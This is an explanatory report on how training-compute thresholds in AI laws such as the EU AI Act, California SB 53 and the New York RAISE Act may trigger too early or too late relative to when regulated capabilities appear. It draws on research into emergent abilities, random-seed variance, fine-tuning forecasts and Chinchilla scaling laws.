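# Why training compute may mistime when regulated AI capabilities appear

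## Why do AI laws count training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have used it in their rules to identify the models that need the closest attention. They usually set a compute threshold, which is a number of operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26 (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros), above which a model or its developer takes on extra legal duties.

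Lawmakers adopted these numbers as a proxy for what they are concerned about, which is what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but developers have to plan and pay for a training run in advance, so the amount of compute is known early. Much of the argument about compute thresholds is about how closely the time a model crosses a threshold matches the time these capabilities appear.

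### From parameters and tokens to a number

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

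Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The term causes some confusion because chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, while legal thresholds count the total over the whole of training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand A100s a year, and a run of 10^26 would take roughly ten thousand. Actual runs need more chips or more time because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

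Developers can estimate the total without metering any chips. The rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting steps. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as the prediction did, so four more. The rule ignores some smaller costs, and for models that switch on only part of their parameters for each token, N should be the part in use.

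For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13), the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the European threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed that threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take about 167 trillion tokens at that size, or a larger model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens also comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a law that counts FLOP treats it the same as the first model, although their capabilities may differ a good deal.

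### The lines in current law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the earliest major measure of this kind. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but its main compute threshold is still in use.

| Rule | Compute line | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | In force |
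| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The model becomes a "frontier model" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The model becomes a "frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | The model becomes a "frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | The operator may owe risk-management duties | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
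| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | The developer had to report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can contest that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or impact.

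In the three American state laws, compute alone determines whether a model is covered. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, covers any broadly trained, general model above 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same wording. All three reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois act was signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois compute threshold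 matches the one in Executive Order 14110, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

South Korea's science ministry set a similar threshold at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP or more, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists two further criteria: the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potential broad impact on fundamental rights. Reaching the compute threshold may therefore not be enough for the rule to apply.

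The US federal government has moved away from a fixed number. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a newer executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models. The order gives no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The firm estimates that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

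The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, a gap that Heim and Koessler interpret as a difference of policy. European lawmakers wanted to cover the most capable systems already on the market, while the Biden administration wanted notice of future ones. In mid-2024, the European threshold fell within the range of the leading models, with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it by outside estimates, but no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26. The training compute of notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows tenfold in only about twenty months. By April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the European threshold as out of date and expected tens of models to pass it within months.

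### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny. Capability tests and risk assessments of those models should then determine which precautions the developer has to take.

The argument for counting training compute starts from scaling laws, the fairly regular curves along which a model's loss falls as training compute rises. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused. People also use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures can do more harm. If all this holds, it makes sense to look for new dangers first in the largest training runs.

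Heim and Koessler agree that a good test of hacking ability is better evidence about hacking than a FLOP count, but they reply that a filter has to work early and cheaply. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to calculate its size beforehand. European legislators relied on the same fact. In the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, they observe that training takes considerable planning and an up-front allocation of computing resources, which makes it workable to ask providers for early notice. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. By then a thief may already have copied the model, whereas a developer that knows how large its run will be can tighten security before the run starts.

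Outsiders can also check a compute figure. A company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. And compute is harder to game than a test score. A developer could tune a model to do badly on one benchmark while leaving its abilities mostly intact, but cutting compute and changing nothing else makes the model weaker.

That depends heavily on the condition "and changes nothing else." Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this but class it as natural progress, not evasion. That is fair as a description of the developer's motives, but it matters less to the regulator, because the more efficient model falls below the threshold either way.

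A high compute threshold also spares most universities and start-ups the burden of regulation, because few of them spend enough on a single training run to reach it. By the study's estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for Nvidia's H100 chips and excluding staff and preliminary experiments. California's legislature had the same aim, and its findings in the AGORA text include the wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This protection weakens over time as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would halve the cost of reaching either threshold in about that time.

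Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the measure used as a filter, the lighter and more reversible the resulting duties should be. Suitable duties include notifying a regulator, running tests and reporting the results. They can also include some precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, if the developer may drop them when tests show little danger. Regulators in other fields already use simple measures as filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic-risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

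### What the defenders concede

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect.

The link between compute and loss has been observed for particular ways of building and training models, and it is not guaranteed to continue. New methods could weaken it, and pretraining could come to matter less for what a finished model can do. The link between loss and capability is less reliable. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling. On other tasks, ability seemed to jump, at least on tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer. Risk depends on many things besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it, how capable they are, whether AI helps defenders more than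 attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the connection between compute and risk to be gradual. A good part of their case depends on that forecast, because regulators can adjust a threshold to keep up with a slow change, but a number written into a statute will lag behind a fast one.

Specialised models are a further difficulty. AI tools for biology, such as systems that predict the structure of proteins, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. This is why Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for them at 10^23 operations. By mid-2024, one model had already crossed it, according to an outside estimate. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a threshold for biology made sense, because there is little research on scaling in that field and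 because so many laboratories could afford to reach it.

The legislators were hardly more confident in the number. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the Act came into force, and calls the figure an initial threshold to be adjusted later. California's findings, in the AGORA text, acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

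### The capabilities behind the number

A regulated capability is an ability that a law or safety policy is meant to cover. The American state laws define "catastrophic risk" to require a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

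The European list is longer and looser. The European Commission's *Recital 110* also covers weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control, and adds models that copy themselves or train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias, and disinformation. The law defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model could be able to help with a weapon and still fall short of the standard because newer models had become more capable overall. The American definition of catastrophic risk uses a fixed threshold of 50 casualties, but it applies only to models that already meet the compute threshold.

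### Late and early triggers

Judging whether a compute threshold comes at the right time requires a date, or at least a point in training, to compare it with. A capability arrives when a model first reaches a stated score on a stated test under a stated way of drawing out its ability. Suppose the test has 50 tasks, each requiring the model to find and exploit a software flaw, and 30 successes count as a pass. The testers give the model a standard set of hacking tools and ten attempts at each task. The capability arrives when a model first completes 30 tasks under these conditions. With no tools and only one attempt per task, the same model might complete only 12, and the testers would date the arrival later even though the model had not changed.

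A late trigger is a rule that takes effect after the capability has arrived, or never takes effect. Imagine a company, Alder, that trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. After some skilful post-training, which adds little to the total, the model solves 34 of the 50 tasks. It is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, and would not be one even if it solved all 50. In the EU, it exceeds the threshold, so the presumption applies. If Alder continued training it and passed 10^26 FLOP a year later, the state laws would apply only then, a year after the model gained the ability.

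An early trigger occurs when a rule takes effect on a model that lacks the capability. Imagine another company, Birch, whose model has 300 billion parameters and is trained on 60 trillion tokens of news, fiction and conversation in two hundred languages, with almost no computer code. Its training takes 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds every threshold in the table, but it solves only four of the 50 tasks. Birch must still do the paperwork if its revenue and markets bring it under these laws. It could try to rebut the presumption in Europe, but the definitions in the three state laws don't allow for a rebuttal.

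The two errors have different consequences. Birch loses some money and staff time, which Heim and Koessler are willing to accept from a filter as long as the duties stay light. In Alder's case, the state authorities may not learn that there is anything to investigate. California's law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but does not require it.

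## Does a capability switch on at a fixed amount of compute?

If serious hacking skill appeared in every model at, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, lawmakers could set a threshold slightly below that number, and the law would cover each developer shortly before its models gained the skill. In 2022 there was some reason to hope for this, because researchers kept finding abilities that large models had and small models seemed to lack entirely. Since then, the amount of compute at which an ability appears has come to look much less fixed.

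### The early jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases from published work. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

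The Word in Context test shows how badly a forecast could go wrong. It measures how well a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. GPT-3 could not beat chance on it, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

All these figures are far below today's legal thresholds and come from models that are now several generations old. Even among those models, the same ability appeared at different amounts of compute. Google's LaMDA models made the jump in arithmetic at about 10^23 FLOP, five times the figure for GPT-3. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data could lower it.

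### Twenty steps in a row

Some of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right to pass. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it passes with probability p^20.

| Success rate per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
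| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |

The model's score rises from 16 to 19, a gain of less than a fifth, when a grader gives credit for each step, but it rises thirtyfold when the grader counts only finished tasks, with most of that increase coming at the end. A small test exaggerates the effect further. With 50 tasks, a model that completes 1.2% of them on average will more often than not complete none and appear to have no ability.

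Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains most of the reported jumps. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on problems with longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger test, they found that even the smallest models got some answers completely right, more often than by chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for choosing the right option.

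This explains the arithmetic results well, but it is less comforting for a regulator than the word "mirage" suggests. An intruder who gets 19 of 20 steps right may still not get in, so for many regulated capabilities the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and that score does rise sharply. The smooth curve does offer warning. Someone measuring success per step would have seen the model at 0.85 and then at 0.90, and would have had some idea that the sharp rise was coming.

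The formula is also a simplification because a model's errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and a model that lacks one essential skill may fail at the same step every time, even if it does the other 19 well.

Scoring does not account for every jump either. A multiple-choice question has only one step, so partial credit has to come from the probability the model gives each option. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured this for MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The probability of the right answer stayed at the level of guessing for a long stretch of training and then began to climb. The Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers, improved earlier, but only up to the value a model would get by giving all four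 options equal probability, so the model had become less confidently wrong without learning to answer the questions.

### Loss stands between compute and skill

That study was mainly about whether compute is the right thing to plot on the horizontal axis at all. Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested saved copies (checkpoints) about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch for various lengths of time. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same 12 tests for every model.

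When the team plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points from models of different sizes fell on one curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly got about the same scores if they had reached the same loss. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were the two exams and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. The study describes the score on such a task, measured above chance, as

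score = 0 while L ≥ η, and f(L) once L < η

where L is the loss, η is the tipping point (here about 2.2) and f rises as L falls.

This formula does not include compute. Compute matters because developers use it to lower the loss, and some reach a lower loss than others with the same amount, depending on how they divide it between model size and data. If η is the same for two companies and one trains less efficiently, its model will gain the skill at a higher FLOP count. Du and colleagues cite the example of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, thanks to more tokens and better data filtering. A law that ranks models by FLOP would have placed GPT-3 above LLaMA.

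Pretraining loss has a serious limitation of its own, because a loss of 2.2 on one mixture of documents doesn't mean the same thing as 2.2 on another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,000 checkpoints to see what changes the relationship between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on test questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted the whole curve relating the two losses, while model size and training settings made almost no difference and even a very different architecture made little.

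Work from 2026 mostly supports this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited supply of data and reports that runs of every kind and size fell on a single curve of test performance against loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the same relationship as a working assumption, provided the data stay fixed.

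Even a shared curve may be hard to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, wobbled, went down or showed no trend. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

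So a regulator could not simply replace the 10^25 FLOP threshold with a loss threshold of 2.2. The imaginary company Birch trained its model on almost no code, so the model might reach a very low loss on news and fiction and still be very bad at hacking. Alder's model might be good at hacking despite a higher loss.

### The same recipe, two outcomes

Two training runs with the same data, model size and settings can still turn out differently. Each run starts from random parameters and reads the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they rarely see how much the seed affects the result.

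In one experiment from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums fairly well and a group that could not, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size is therefore likely to see a sudden jump, even though the chance of success is rising gradually.

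Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team started with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of the last layers with random numbers and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share of MMLU questions was above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or more. For the larger model, a 10% share was enough for every run to do so.

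The two groups remained separate under partial-credit scoring, which is evidence against scoring being the whole explanation. Pretraining loss across the 80 runs formed a single smooth hump, so it could not be used to tell which models had the skill. This qualifies the finding of Du and colleagues, because models with equal loss may have equal scores on average while chance still partly determines which of them have a particular skill.

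The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence than its 80 seeds suggest, because it used repaired models rather than complete training runs. Much of the skill it measured was also answering in the required format, which is very different from designing a weapon. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs from Pythia, a family of open models whose makers had trained some of the smaller sizes with ten different seeds. They examined checkpoints from models with 14 million to 410 million parameters to find when each first got a simple task right, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The timing varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

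The study also traced the skill's abrupt appearance to attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier words it uses when predicting the next one. The skill appeared when several heads began drawing on the right words. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier checkpoint could do most of the task too.

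Larger models learned the skills after fewer training steps on average. But at the same number of tokens per step, each step takes roughly 30 times as much compute for the largest of these models as for the smallest. The model that learns a skill in the fewest steps can therefore use the most FLOP to learn it, and legal thresholds are measured in FLOP.

Nobody has published an experiment like this on models near 10^25 FLOP, and there are reasons to think that luck matters less there. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Average scores over many tests also vary little between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026),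 three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a collection of tests. But such an average can easily hide a skill that is present in one run and absent in another, and the laws concern particular skills. There may also always be some skill at the edge of what the largest models can learn, where the odds of learning it are still changing.

The order in which skills appear seems more dependable than the timing. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ordered the tasks by when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on them. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Copying came first, multi-step arithmetic came late, and a combined task usually followed the simpler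 tasks it was made from. The point in training at which a skill appeared varied from model to model. The agreement on order also disappeared when the researchers measured arrival against each model's own best score, so the order depends on how arrival is defined.

This could be modestly useful to a safety team. If a model has just learned the components of a dangerous task, it may learn the task itself next, whatever the FLOP count. However, the 91 tasks were simple ones, such as putting a word into capitals, and the pattern may not hold for something as complex as a cyberattack.

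### Fine-tuning as an early sign

A more direct way to get warning is to train the current model on the task and see how well it does. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* with OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the school mathematics problems, a test of common sense and a test of grammar. With ordinary prompting, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near the level of guessing on all four. The two larger models scored above that level before their training ended.

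Fine-tuning on the task moved the jump to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The team described the jump with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. The researchers fine-tuned the small checkpoints on different amounts of data and measured how E moved. They then extrapolated that pattern down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model would show the skill without fine-tuning, and checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

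On all four tests, the predicted E was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true value. On MMLU, the researchers could still predict the jump using only checkpoints with 4.3 times less training compute. The figure was 3.9 times for mathematics, but only 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported for notable models, the warning would come between a little under six months and about a year ahead. That would be enough time to prepare safeguards for the next model, though probably not to pass a law.

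Snell and colleagues also forecast performance on APPS, a harder set of programming problems, of which even the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. They expected Llama 2 models to start improving at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest model in that series has 70 billion, so nobody has been able to check the forecast.

It is not clear why the method works. Fine-tuning might reveal a skill the model already has in some form, or it might speed up learning that would have happened anyway. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) favours the first explanation, because fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples raised a pretrained model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. A thousand examples do seem too few to teach mathematics from scratch. The difference matters for the law because a skill that takes so little fine-tuning to bring out was,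 for practical purposes, already there when pretraining finished.

Fine-tuning doesn't affect all models equally, either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but some did worse. Snell and colleagues caution that their approach may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. Most of the capabilities that worry regulators also require combining many skills.

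### What "arrival" can mean

The date a capability appears depends on elicitation, the way testers draw out a model's ability, and we can use the step arithmetic to estimate how much. Suppose each of the 50 tasks in the first section's hacking test takes 20 steps, and the pass mark is still 30 tasks. With one attempt per task, a model would need to get each step right about 97.5% of the time to pass on average. With ten independent attempts per task, and credit if any of them succeeds, it would need only about 88.5%. Raising a model from the lower figure to the higher one might take much more training compute. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying after nine failures.

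Even with the same recipe, the random seed affects how much compute a run needs to gain a capability. In an invented example, 5% of a recipe's possible runs would pass the test at 10^24 FLOP, half at 10^25 and 95% at 10^26. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of gradual rise in their small models. If twenty developers each used this recipe and stopped just short of the European threshold, about ten would have a model with the capability and no presumption of systemic risk. If they stopped just short of the American threshold, about nineteen would have a model with the capability. If better elicitation brought out the same skill at a quarter of the compute, half the runs would pass at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

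Even with the test, the pass mark and the elicitation method fixed, a statement such as "this capability arrives at 10^25 FLOP" is incomplete without a probability. Which probability to use is partly a policy choice. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, a regulator would probably want the threshold near the point where one training run in a hundred produces the capability. For a milder danger, the regulator might accept the point where half of them do, which in this example could require more than ten times as much compute.

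## How far can model size, training length and hyperparameters shift arrival at equal compute?

Training runs can differ by chance, but also because developers make different choices. With the same amount of compute, one developer may train a very large model briefly and another may train a small model for a long time. They may also choose different hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data tend to gain a skill at about the same pretraining loss, so we can compare all these choices by the loss they produce. For any run, we can then ask how much compute a well-planned run would have needed to reach the same loss.

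### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their final losses with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are the parameter and training token counts, as before. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and it is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. A and B scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

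A run is compute-optimal if its N and D give the lowest loss for its compute. To find them, we can use the rule C ≈ 6ND to replace D with C/(6N), and then look for the N at which the loss stops falling. At that point,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

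DeepMind tested the idea by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute it had used for Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. Two agreed with the ratio they used for Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, a formula with fitted constants, gave about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and the original paper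 had rounded its constants too heavily. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

These give a ≈ 0.51 and b ≈ 0.49, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at almost the same rate, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two methods had suggested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and also found that its recommendations held.

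### Ten times the text, a tenth of the model

The table applies the corrected constants to runs of exactly 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The figures were calculated for this report and were not published by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Optimal run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 | 1.928 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
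| 312 billion (optimal) | 5.3 trillion | 17 | 1.912 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 156 billion | 10.7 trillion | 68 | 1.915 | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 62 billion | 26.7 trillion | 430 | 1.928 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 31 billion | 53 trillion | 1,700 | 1.945 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last row shows overtraining, which means training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size. With a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the tokens, the run ends at a loss of 1.945 instead of 1.912. Most of that loss is E, which no amount of training can remove, but the part that training can reduce is about a third larger in the overtrained model. An optimal run would reach the same loss with about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than a fifth of the compute.

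If a regulated capability arrives at a loss of 1.945, it would appear in the small model just as the run reached the European threshold, and in an optimal run at less than a fifth of that compute. Smaller departures from the optimum waste much less compute. Halving the model and doubling the text wastes only about 16%, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point.

By this formula, the penalty depends only on how far a run is from the optimal split, so it would be the same at 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP. The corrections don't change the penalty much either, since the original unrounded constants give a factor of 4.9.

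The example extrapolates the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and their largest fixed budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The example's budget of 10^25 FLOP is more than 3,000 times that, and about 17 times what Chinchilla used. Its small model also trains on roughly a hundred times more text than any model in the fit. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested predictions for overtrained models, but only up to 640 tokens per parameter.

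The true penalty may be larger. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that fits of this kind overestimate the benefit of more text when a run already uses a lot of text relative to its model size. The shape of the formula is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which had lower errors in most tests. When both formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs and used to predict much larger ones, the new formula's error was about a sixth of the old one's, but the errors were nearly equal when both were fitted to the full set. A factor of five is therefore best read as "several times."

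### Why developers accept the loss

A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run for as long as it stays in service.

A compute-optimal run that reaches a loss of 1.945 would produce a model with about 131 billion parameters. The overtrained model, with 31 billion, takes about 8.2 × 10^24 more FLOP to train but uses about 2 × 10^11 fewer FLOP per token. After some 41 trillion tokens of use, these savings offset the extra training compute. The smaller model also fits on smaller machines, which matters to people who want to run it on their own computers.

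The case for small models is stronger if users let a model try a problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares models under one fixed budget for training and another for running the model, so smaller models get more attempts. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters got at least one attempt right 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best Chinchilla-style model, which had 455 million parameters. The overtrained models did better on all eight tests. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to large models.

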